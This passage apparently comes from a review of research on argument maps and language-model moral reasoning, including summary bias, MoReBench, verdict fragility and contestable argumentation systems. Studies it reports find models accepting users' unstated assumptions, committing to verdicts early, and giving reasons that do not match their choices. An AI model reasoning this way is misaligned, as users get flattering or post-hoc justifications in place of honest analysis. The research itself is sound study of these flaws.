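In the second debate, provisions 12, 13 and 14 each had a strength of 0.50, meaning the two sides were evenly matched. Haiku's summary raised all three to 0.90, and Sonnet's raised them to between 0.78 and 0.82. Standard measures of summary quality did little to reveal these changes. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, scored all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84.

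The perfect scores for acceptance are uninformative. No provision was accepted under Dung's rules in any of the graphs, so each provision's status matched trivially. One unanswered objection defeats a provision under these rules, so a summary that kept one such objection to each provision and omitted the rest of the opposition would also have scored 1.00.

The balance scores also need care, because even a small change in a provision's strength counts as a failure if it crosses 0.5. Sonnet's summary, for example, failed on provision 15 by moving it from 0.47 to 0.54, a change of less than 0.1. Many of the provisions started close to 0.5, so small changes could produce many such failures. This cannot explain Haiku's balance score for the second debate, because its summary changed every provision's strength by more than 0.1.

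The number of arguments alone can also change a provision's strength. Suppose thirty arguments support a provision and fifteen attack it, each with the base score of 0.2 that the researchers used. DF-QuAD gives the provision a strength of 0.52, because so many arguments bring both sides close to their maximum. A summary that kept a fifth of each side, six supporters and three attackers, would give it 0.62, so it would fail the test for accurate strength even though it preserves the ratio.

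Loops may add to the problem, though only the summaries' graphs could contain them. Under DF-QuAD, two sentences that support each other and have no attackers raise each other's strength almost to 1. In Haiku's summary, provision 15 had three direct supporters and one attacker. If each of these four had a strength of 0.2, the provision's strength would be 0.64. The reported figure is 0.89, so other sentences must have strengthened the supporters. If some of those links formed loops, the extraction method exaggerated the summary's bias. Even without this strengthening, the summary would have turned slight opposition into support.

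Errors in the links could matter more. Haiku chose the right label for 68% of the annotated pairs, and those pairs came from debates, not summaries. Provision 15 calls for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. Haiku counted a sentence saying that Europe should invest in education, research and innovation as support, though it has little to do with that programme. It counted a sentence about a speaker who opposed protecting failing national economies as an attack. If Haiku makes such mistakes more often with a summary's reported speech than with direct speech, some of the difference between the graphs will come from the extractor.

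Cunningham and colleagues tried other base scores, but this does not test the links. Testing them would require people to label the links for some provisions in both a debate and its summary. The main comparison covers only two debates, and the prompt asked for a comprehensive summary without mentioning balance. The examples make it likely that Haiku's summaries left out opposition, but the figures are too uncertain to show how often or how badly language models do this in general.

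A summary could yield an accurate score for every provision and still be unfaithful, because inventing an objection and omitting a real one of equal strength would leave the balance unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the share of a summary's arguments that appear in the debate and the share of the debate's arguments that appear in the summary. They did not calculate either share, because doing so requires a reliable way to recognise the same argument in different words.

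### When annotators draw different maps

All of these tests compare a machine's output with a human answer, but people can have good reasons to map the same text differently. For example, the statement that Carla has a spare supply of insulin seems both to attack the objection that Hal endangers her life and to support Hal's claim to the insulin, so one annotator may mark it as an attack and another as support.

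The choice changes the result. If D (the spare supply) attacks C (the danger to Carla), the preferred extensions are the familiar {A, D} and {B, D}. If D instead supports A, nothing attacks C, so C defeats A. D also makes a supported attack on B, because D supports A and A attacks B. The only preferred extension is {C, D}, which contains neither A (Hal may take the insulin) nor B (he may not).

Asking a third annotator to choose one label produces a single map but discards the other reading, much as Delphi's majority labels discarded dissent. The disagreement lost here is about how the arguments fit together, and readers of the map cannot tell which links the annotators disputed.

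Some disagreements are mistakes, as when an annotator misreads a sentence, lacks the surrounding context or misunderstands the instructions. The gap between students and experts on the German passages suggests that training matters. Asking annotators to explain their labels would help separate these errors from defensible differences. A mapmaker could then keep the defensible labels and check which conclusions hold under each of them. In the example, D is accepted on both maps, while the status of A and B depends on the disputed link.

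Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because twenty disputed links with two possible labels each produce 1,048,576 maps. It would be more useful to find the individual links whose labels change what happens to a provision, and show readers those links with the annotators' reasons for each label.

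## Whether language models name the considerations that matter

Argument mining starts from a text that already contains arguments. When someone describes Hal's situation to a language model and asks what he should do, the model has no such text and has to supply the considerations itself. It may leave out one that matters, such as the danger to Carla, or pad its answer with others that matter little.

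### Values, rights and duties instead of a judgment

An early system that listed considerations grew out of Delphi. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, took 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi's public demonstration and had OpenAI's GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each one. This produced 218,000 entries, about seven per situation. They then trained a smaller open model, Kaleido, to do four things:

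- generate a value, right or duty that bears on a situation;
- score how relevant it is;
- label it as supporting the act, opposing it, or doing either depending on context;
- explain the connection in a sentence.

For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, the entries might be honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts for it. The system builds a full list by generating 100 candidates, dropping those with low relevance scores and removing near-duplicates.

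It is hard to tell whether such a list is complete. Three annotators unanimously approved 91% of the GPT-4 entries they checked, and when asked for missing entries, they suggested any only 0.35% of the time. The lists may have been nearly complete, or paid workers may have had little reason to think hard about what was missing. Raters also compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's, which averaged seven items. The percentages are how often they chose Kaleido's list.

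| Version of Kaleido | Items per list | Better coverage | More accurate | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lists | 5.0 | 27% | 32% | 39% |
| Standard | 8.2 | 65% | 59% | 56% |
| No relevance filter | 11.2 | 81% | 64% | 52% |
| Long lists | 11.1 | 86% | 69% | 58% |

Longer lists cover more, but there is no obvious reason they should also be more accurate. Removing the filter for irrelevant items even raised the accuracy rating, although it lowered the overall rating. The raters probably gave some credit for length alone.

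The relevance score has a related weakness. Kaleido learned to score relevance by distinguishing the entries GPT-4 had listed for a situation from those it had listed for other situations, so the score predicts what GPT-4 would mention. When Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people about each of 700 entries, the correlation between the score and the share who found an entry relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size.

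A system that looks for considerations on both sides may also invent a defence of something indefensible. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with ten plainly bad acts and ten plainly good ones, and Kaleido produced no support for the bad acts and no opposition to the good ones. They call this limited evidence. In a milder case, where a driver honks ten times at someone who cut him off, Kaleido listed a "duty to express displeasure" in favour of honking. A map could include that claim together with the objection that nobody has such a duty. Kaleido's list has no place for the objection because it connects each entry only to the act.

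This limitation matters when Sorensen and colleagues turn the list back into a verdict. They add up

relevance × valence

over all the entries, where valence is positive for support and negative for opposition. If Carla's spare supply were an entry in favour of Hal taking the insulin, it would add to the total but leave the danger to her at full strength. In the four-argument graph, by contrast, the spare supply defeats the argument from that danger. Kaleido can adjust if the spare supply is part of the situation's description, since its scores respond to context. It treats health as a reason against kissing someone when the description mentions that he is sick, for example. But a reader would see only a changed score, without the reply that explains it.

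Later work in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) focused on people rather than situations. It inferred a written profile of someone's values from a set of their judgments, and the profile kept more than 70% of the information that helped to predict further judgments. Sorensen also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tends to narrow the model's range of answers when many are valid. A model trained this way might keep listing the same few considerations.

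Other researchers used the original data to test models' verdicts, although it had been collected to get beyond them. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) asked 12 open models to choose between labels such as "support" and "oppose" and explain their choice. Prompts that named a value system and an ethical theory improved accuracy, but accuracy depended only on the label, not the explanation.

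### A benchmark written by philosophers

Researchers can write down beforehand what a good analysis should contain, instead of asking raters whether a finished list looks good. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, almost two thirds of whom had doctorates. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria and another reviewed it, giving 23,018 criteria in total. The model advises a person in 59% of the dilemmas and has to act itself in the rest.

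Every criterion has a weight, which amounts to the expert's own ranking of what matters. Weights run from +3 for something critically important to −3 for a critical mistake. The model gets credit for including what a positive criterion describes and for avoiding what a negative one describes. Its score is

100 × (total size of the weights it gets credit for) / (total size of all the weights)

where size ignores the minus sign. A rubric for Hal and Carla might contain four criteria:

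| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognises that Hal will die without insulin | +3 |
| Recognises that Carla may need the dose herself | +3 |
| Explains how her spare supply affects the danger to her | +2 |
| Advises Hal to threaten Carla | −3 |

An answer that mentions both dangers, ignores the spare supply and recommends no threats gets 9 of the 11 points, for a score of 82. A blank answer scores 27, because it also recommends no threats. Blank answers would usually do worse on the real benchmark, where fewer than one criterion in ten is negative.

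Grading thousands of answers by hand would be slow, so Chiu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. They compared its decisions with those of human experts for three models' answers and for the two kinds of dilemma. Its lowest F1 score in these five comparisons was 76 out of 100. GPT-5 reached 77 at about eighty times the cost. Two experts who graded the same answers agreed well (κ = 0.75), so the criteria were reasonably clear.

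The main results come from the thinking traces of 14 models. A thinking trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and whether that text determines the answer is a separate matter. The criteria fall into five groups:

| What the criteria assess | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 13.1% | 53.6% |
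| Explaining how considerations bear on one another | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helping the user to act | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The averages above match the paper's results for individual models, but its running text gives lower averages, including 41.5% for explaining how considerations bear on one another. The models scored highest on avoiding harm, which a trace can partly achieve by giving little advice.

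Comparisons between models are less reliable. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, satisfied 69% of the criteria for identifying considerations, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 32%. However, companies with closed models usually release only summaries of their thinking traces, so Gemini may have lost credit for considerations that the summary left out. Chiu and colleagues also compared five model families, and the largest model did not score highest in any of them. They suggest that smaller models write out more intermediate steps. After they corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

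Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong analyses of 30 dilemmas, with one group defending one conclusion and a second group defending the opposite. The two groups' analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests that the rubrics do not favour a particular verdict. These averages could also indicate what a good score is, but they are hard to compare with the models' scores. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 100, while its printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1, so the experts' averages could mean about 54 or about 77 out of 100. If 54 is right, many models already match the experts.

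### Uneven skill with ethical theories

In a smaller companion test, models had to reason within one assigned moral theory, with 30 examples for each of five theories. The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology, which grounds duties in principles that everyone could follow, and 64.8% on act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the well-being it produces. They did significantly worse on Aristotelian virtue ethics (58.0%) and on Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which derives morality from bargains that self-interested people would accept. On the fifth theory, Scanlon's contractualism, scores ranged from 41% to 72%.

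Chiu and colleagues call this pattern partiality. They suggest that Kantian and utilitarian arguments may be more common in academic writing, or that training on people's preferences may favour them. But the test measures how well models apply a theory when told to, so it does not show which theory they lean towards without that instruction. Each theory also has its own rubrics, and those for virtue ethics may be harder to satisfy. If someone building a map asks a model for a virtue ethicist's view of Hal, the model may write a weak version, and readers may conclude that the theory itself is weak.

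### Asking models to write the rubric

A model that omits a consideration from its answer might still have named it if asked for a complete list. In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar pointed out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the experts had written lists while the models had written essays. They asked models to write a rubric of at least 20 criteria, then had gpt-oss-120b check whether each human criterion made the same point as a criterion on the model's list. The scores below come from 100 dilemmas and use the experts' weights.

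| Model | Captured in its own rubric | Score for its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that the open-ended answers understated what the frontier models could list. The results for small models are more puzzling, because Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a phone, came within three points of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. But the check may be lenient, since a broad criterion such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could match many specific ones. Comparing the human criteria with a model's rubric for a different dilemma would help test this. If that rubric also matched a large share of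 them, much of the apparent success would come from generic criteria.

The two columns also measure different abilities. More than a third of the human criteria are about how an answer reasons. To satisfy one of these in an essay, a model has to connect the considerations to its conclusion, but to capture it in a rubric, the model only has to write that a good answer should connect them. Someone can know that an answer about Hal should weigh his life against Carla's without being able to weigh them. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing rubrics is a different task from writing analyses, and they say that rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation really follows from the reasoning.

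### What the extra considerations were

Zhu and Lazar also looked for criteria that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They turned each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and counted two criteria as a match if the cosine similarity of their lists was at least 0.70. GPT-5.4 separately read both rubrics and picked out the unique criteria. A criterion counted as unique only if both methods agreed. Across 11 models and the 100 dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to contain the most unique material, they found 5,748 criteria unique to the models and 2,542 unique to the experts, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

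The threshold has a large effect on how much the models seem to miss. With cosine similarity alone, 46.5% of the human concepts in all 500 public dilemmas had no match in the models' rubrics. When gpt-oss-120b judged whether two criteria made the same point, the frontier models missed only 11% to 16%. The two figures cover different samples and count criteria differently, but the gap is large. Zhu and Lazar warn that two criteria can express the same concern and score below 0.70, or score above it and differ in detail. Such a difference can be decisive in ethics, even when the wording is almost the same, as in "Carla can spare the insulin" and "Carla cannot spare the insulin."

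Longer lists explain some of the models' advantage. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with 23 for the experts, and had the highest ratio of unique criteria, 4.44 to 1. GPT-5.4 also judged which criteria were unique. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many criteria as the experts and still had a ratio of 1.63 to 1, so length cannot explain all of the advantage.

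The kind of criteria the models added matters more than the number. Most of their surplus fell into two categories, practical wisdom or framing (such as presenting the dilemma fairly and suggesting steps to take) and humility about what one knows. Without those categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. The experts contributed slightly more unique criteria about consequences, 917 to the models' 878.

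One dilemma asks whether a journalist should write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Two points appeared only in the experts' rubric: someone else may write the feature if this journalist refuses, and the other members of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4 added that the journalist should consult an editor and remember that the investigation is unfinished. The experts' first point is especially important to a map of the dispute because it is an objection to the argument that refusing would deny the band publicity. Consulting an editor is sensible advice, and a journalist might find it more useful than another objection, but it doesn't answer any of the arguments about whether to write the feature.

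Adding considerations can also make a map worse. Each one gives a person more to read, and under a numerical semantics such as DF-QuAD, a few minor objections can together outweigh a serious one. A better measure would be whether adding a consideration changes which conclusions a reader can defend.

### Rewriting the human criteria

Many of the experts' criteria combine several demands, which makes them harder to meet. In one dilemma, a student wants to keep a German shepherd in a dormitory. GPT-5.4's answer failed a human criterion that required it to assess "honestly" whether a small room was "suitable and humane" for the dog, but met its own simpler criterion about the dog's welfare. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria that made similar points. Answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4% of the time.

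They then applied MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote criteria it judged too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some rewrites changed the point of a criterion. In a dilemma about refusing medication, one human criterion required the answer to mention the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version is about the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating, and it leaves out precedent. Dropping the precedent argument may be fair in a test of what most good answers say, but a map would lose an argument that somebody thought worth making.

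The revised benchmark also separates models less well. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scores 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2. Zhu and Lazar see this as a sign that small models can organise moral considerations well, but it could equally mean that the broader criteria are too easy to meet. Their evidence weakens the claim that MoReBench exposed a serious lack of moral knowledge. It doesn't show whether models can work out how the considerations affect one another.

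### Rewarding a model for arguing well

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the small model they had rewarded for its arguments became more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. The way they trained it helps explain why.

The model judged its own arguments by comparing all 28 pairs from each group of eight in both orders. If the two orders gave different results, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments longer than the others in their group received a penalty.

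Poor judging alone does not explain the results. Before training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated. When it gave the same answer in both orders, it chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where people's preferences were strongest. The reward therefore tracked something people recognise as quality in an argument. But no human checked whether the reward also did this for the model's own arguments, and people can rate an argument highly while disagreeing with its moral conclusion.

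The trained model also accepted the user's assumptions more often, in 7.5% of replies to requests for advice, up from 5.2%. A larger model used as an independent judge also found an increase. Suppose Hal writes that Carla has plenty of insulin and asks how to explain to her afterwards that he took some. A reply that goes straight to the explanation treats the spare supply as a fact, although Carla's safety depends on it in the four-argument graph. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the user's question.

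Consistency did not take training to achieve. When the researchers showed the original model four chosen examples of good answers, only 2.1% of its verdicts changed with the order of the options, and it sided with the narrator in 26.8% of cases. Both rates were lower than the trained model's. But it accepted the user's assumptions in 29.0% of replies, far more often than the trained model did. A model's verdicts can therefore be consistent because it accepts whatever the user told it.

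The researchers trained the model only once in each version of the experiment. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise made its verdicts steadier but did not improve its judgment. A larger model with a different judge might do better, particularly if the judge could check facts.

### The links that a list leaves out

A model could name all four considerations in the insulin case without specifying how they relate to each other. The result depends on whether Carla's spare supply attacks the argument from her danger or only supports Hal's claim. Both possible maps contain the same considerations, so both would get a perfect score on a test that only counts them.

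There is less evidence about how well models draw such links than about how well they list considerations. Chiu and colleagues found that models' average score was lowest on criteria about how considerations bear on one another, though it was only about five points below their average for identifying considerations. In the European Parliament debates, even the best model often labeled links differently from the experts. A more direct test would give a model the considerations, ask which ones answer which, and then withdraw a fact. If Carla turns out to have no spare insulin, the model should restore the objection about her safety and reconsider Hal's claim, but still treat the insulin as hers.

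Skill at arguing does not ensure that a model names the considerations that matter. If two essays in favour of taking the insulin both omit that Carla might die, a tournament between them does not penalise either essay for leaving this out.

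## Whether a model's answer follows from its map

Suppose a model names all four arguments about Hal and Carla, draws the attacks between them correctly and concludes that Hal may take the insulin. The model could still have decided on "permissible" when it read that Hal was dying, and filled in the map afterwards. An answer is faithful to the map only if the model, or a program connected to it, produced the answer from the map.

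To check whether a model's answer follows from its map, a tester has to change something and ask again. Reading the two side by side isn't enough, because a justification written afterwards can fit the answer perfectly. She can delete D, Carla's spare supply. If the answer stays exactly the same, it probably never depended on D. She can also keep the arguments the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as how the story is told. If the answer changes, something besides the arguments helped produce it.

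### Retelling the same quarrel

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) varied how a conflict was described while keeping the conflict itself the same. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) had to blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information, and then explain the choice in a paragraph. Another model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one kept the central conflict.

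| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial edit, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A retelling in neutral language, in the first or third person | 24.3% |

When the models judged the same unedited post three times, their verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. Against that baseline, trivial edits made no detectable difference, but retelling the story did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a retelling can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems, so a few of the changed verdicts may be reasonable.

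In one post, a man's girlfriend often became very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three models blamed him. DeepSeek's explanation was that he had tried to influence her decision instead of respecting her autonomy, but he had done that in the first version too. His confidence might be a reason to think less of him, but it doesn't show that he respected her autonomy any less when he asked the question.

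The researchers also varied the instructions. By default, each model gave its verdict first and its explanation second. These models write their answers from beginning to end, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Much of this effect could be due to sensitivity to format rather than to writing out the reasons first. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5% of the verdicts without giving the models any extra room to reason.

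Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the request matters more than how the story is told. Their samples make that comparison unreliable. The 100 posts were split equally among four kinds of verdict, including the two least stable, that both people were at fault or that neither was. In more than half of the full collection, the verdict was that only the other person was at fault, and those verdicts were the most stable. A sample with so many borderline cases would show more changed verdicts whatever the researchers altered.

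### Taking a side early

A reasoning model's thinking trace at least comes before its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read 9,819 of them and mark a trace as "early commitment" if the reasoning model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both people. An opening summary of the story did not count as analysis.

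| Model | Took a side early | Contained a serious check of its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 14.0% |
| All three | 58.3% | 28.4% |

A check counted as serious if it could plausibly have changed the verdict. QwQ often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling anything. The share of traces with any check is uncertain, because the paper gives 45.8% in its main text and 85.6% in an appendix.

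Gemini was shown the final verdict when it judged each trace, which might have led it to mistake an early remark for a commitment. Human annotators who saw only the opening part of 99 traces agreed with Gemini 87% of the time, so showing it the verdict probably didn't distort the figures much.

A model can take a side early in its trace and still be faithful. Someone who reads that Hal will be dead by morning may lean towards letting him take the insulin, then change their mind after learning about Carla's danger. Taking a side early becomes a problem when nothing later in the trace could change the verdict. The traces can't show how often that happened, but thinking made the verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude gave the same verdict under three versions of the instructions for 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% for R1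 and 58.6% for V3, the model that R1 is based on.

### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked whether the reasons in a model's answer matched the action it recommended. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. A judge model sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stage reason from fear of punishment, people at Stage 4 from law and social order, and people at the top two stages from abstract principles. The judge put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues place only about 20% of people.

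Overall, the reasons and actions were associated (Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But some models repeatedly gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions the researchers classed as Stage 3 or 4. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling". It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

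The finding depends on whether an action has a stage. The paper's charts divide actions into those that break a rule and those that follow one, and treat rule-breaking as the choice that fits high-stage reasoning. But high-stage reasoning can also lead someone to follow a rule, as when a doctor tells a patient the truth because she respects the patient's right to know. In Hal's case, an answer that appeals to the value of every human life and then tells him to leave the insulin alone might look decoupled. If C is on the map, the answer makes sense, because Carla's life is also at risk.

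We can't judge whether a choice fits the reasons for it without knowing how those reasons bear on one another, and a stage doesn't show that. The study is better evidence that models use the same elevated vocabulary everywhere. Almost all of them broke the rule in the trolley problem and followed it in the dilemma about the doctor, but the stage of their reasons hardly changed, so the stage doesn't explain why their choices differed.

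### Letting a formula produce the answer

One remedy is to stop asking the model for the answer. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025), Gabriel Freedman and colleagues had a language model write and score the arguments, and left the conclusion to a fixed formula. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, describe the procedure:

1. The model receives a claim and writes one argument for it and one against it.
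2. If the user wants a deeper map, the model writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments.
3. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, in reply to a direct question.
4. An ordinary program applies DF-QuAD to the scores and links, and the final strength of the claim determines the verdict.

The shape of the map limits what it can contain. If each argument can have only one supporter and one attacker, the claim that Hal may take the insulin can have either Carla's property or the danger to her as a direct objection, but not both. The version in *ArgLLM-App* allows up to four of each.

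A model could do the last step itself. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested something close to this by asking models to rank the arguments in debates written as dialogues. The correct ranking came from applying QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD, to a graph that the models did not see. The models' rankings agreed with QuAD's moderately well, but less so when the debates were long or their order was disturbed. Step-by-step instructions and worked examples helped. The models had to work out the links between arguments as well as combine their effects, so the test cannot separate these two kinds of error, neither of which a program with the graph would make.

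The arguments, links and base scores fully determine the result, so anyone can repeat the calculation by hand. Deleting an argument changes the result by exactly the amount the formula gives. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) call such a verdict faithful "by construction".

That guarantee covers only the calculation, not why the model wrote these arguments and left out others, or why it gave Hal's danger 0.8 instead of 0.5. A model that leaned towards "permissible" from the start could score his danger at 0.9 and Carla's property at 0.3, and the formula would return "permissible". The early commitment would then be in the base scores, which is still an improvement because a critic can see the 0.3 and object to it.

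### How far to trust the scores

The Reddit and Kohlberg studies used moral questions, but the original argumentative system and its 2026 successor were instead tested on mostly factual claims. Freedman and colleagues removed statements containing "should" from one source to exclude opinions. The results therefore show how well these systems work on questions with known answers.

The successor sorts claims into true, false and uncertain. Every claim starts with a strength of 0.5. A final strength of 1/3 or less means false, 2/3 or more means true, and anything in between means uncertain. Freedman and colleagues compared this with direct answers from the same small model, Qwen3-8B, on a balanced set of 750 claims and on 1,746 claims that fact-checkers had investigated. Most of the fact-checked claims were false, so the second column averages the accuracy for the three labels.

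| Method | Balanced set | Fact-checkers' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, trained by rewards | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments, all base scores 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
| Arguments, base scores from the untrained model | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Arguments, base scores from a trained model | 0.677 | 0.460 |

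Without training, using a calculation that anyone could inspect reduced accuracy. The model's own base scores also added little. Giving every argument a score of 0.5, so that only the number of arguments on each side mattered, worked almost as well.

The scores were also somewhat unstable. When Freedman and colleagues had the untrained model score several paraphrases of one argument, the scores had a variance of 0.013, or a typical deviation of about 0.11. The simplest insulin calculation, with Hal's danger at 0.8 and Carla's property at 0.6, gave a result of 0.60. If rewording lowered the first score by 0.11 and raised the second by the same amount, the result would fall to 0.49. A system with a cutoff of 0.5 would then change its verdict even though the arguments were the same.

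Training made the scores steadier and the verdicts more accurate, but it had a less welcome effect. GPT-5 had written sets of arguments in descending order of quality, and the researchers checked whether the base scores followed that order. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with it. For the trained scorer with the highest accuracy on the balanced set, the correlation fell to 0.71. Another version, which the researchers also trained to respect the order, reached 0.92, but its accuracy on the balanced set dropped from 0.677 to 0.584. (On the fact-checkers' claims it did slightly better.)

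So the scores that gave the best verdicts were not the ones that best matched the quality of the arguments, because training rewarded scores for leading to the correct label. A reader who sees 0.8 beside an argument will naturally assume the argument is strong, but the score may have been set partly to make the total produce the correct label.

For moral questions, this kind of training requires somebody to provide the correct labels, as does learning weights from judged cases. If the labels were majority opinions, the system would learn to predict majority verdicts, as Delphi does, though it would also produce a map. Freedman and colleagues' maps also have only one layer, so, like Kaleido's lists, they can't include a reply to an argument, such as the point that Carla has a spare supply.

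### Correcting the insulin map

When a map determines the answer, people can correct the map. *ArgLLM-App*, a web application, draws the map and lets users contest it. They can move a slider to change a base score, add a supporting or attacking argument, or use a chat window to type new information, which the system may turn into an argument. The program then recalculates the result.

Suppose the system has built the same scored map that illustrated DF-QuAD. The claim that Hal may take the insulin starts at 0.5. The danger to Hal (0.8) supports the claim, while Carla's ownership of the insulin (0.6) and the danger to her (0.8) attack it. Carla's spare supply, which the model scored at 0.9 because the neighbour reported a full box, attacks the argument about the danger to her. One user knows that the box contained syringes and adds this as an attack on the spare supply, with a base score of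 0.7.

| Strength | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour mistook syringes for insulin | not on the map | 0.70 |
| Carla has a spare supply | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Taking the insulin endangers Carla | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Both attackers of the claim, combined | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Hal may take the insulin | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The correction weakens the spare-supply argument from 0.90 to 0.90 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.27. This restores most of the strength of the argument about the danger to Carla, and the attackers together now slightly outweigh Hal's danger. The verdict changes if the dividing line is 0.5, but both results would count as uncertain under Freedman and colleagues' thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, which may be the more accurate description of a case this close.

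The user could also have reached 0.48 by lowering the score of the spare supply to 0.27, but other readers would then see a low number with no reason for it. If she adds the syringes as an argument instead, Carla's brother can reply that there were two boxes.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, by Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), computes how a map would have to change to produce the answer a user wants. In these maps, each argument has a base score and each link has a weight. The method measures how sensitive the claim's strength is to each link's weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the claim reaches the chosen strength.

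Suppose every link in the corrected insulin map has a weight of 1, which multiplies the strength passing along it. Someone who wants the claim back at 0.5 could give the link from Carla's property a weight of about 0.86, or leave it at 1 and lower the weight of the link from the danger she faces by about the same amount. Either way, they learn that they would have to believe Carla's property or her safety counts about a seventh less against Hal than it does in the map. The calculation doesn't show whether either belief is right, and someone determined to excuse Hal could use it to find the smallest concession that returns the claim to 0.5.

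### When a correction applies to other people

In *ArgLLM-App*, a correction to Hal's map doesn't carry over when another person asks about somebody else's medicine. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) introduced a system called ArgEval to make corrections carry over. ArgEval builds one general map for each option in advance and gives each argument a condition that determines when it applies. For a particular case, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the description. A program then deletes every argument whose condition isn't met, along with any replies attached to it, and calculates the result from what remains. Since all cases share the general maps, a change to an argument affects every case that meets its condition.

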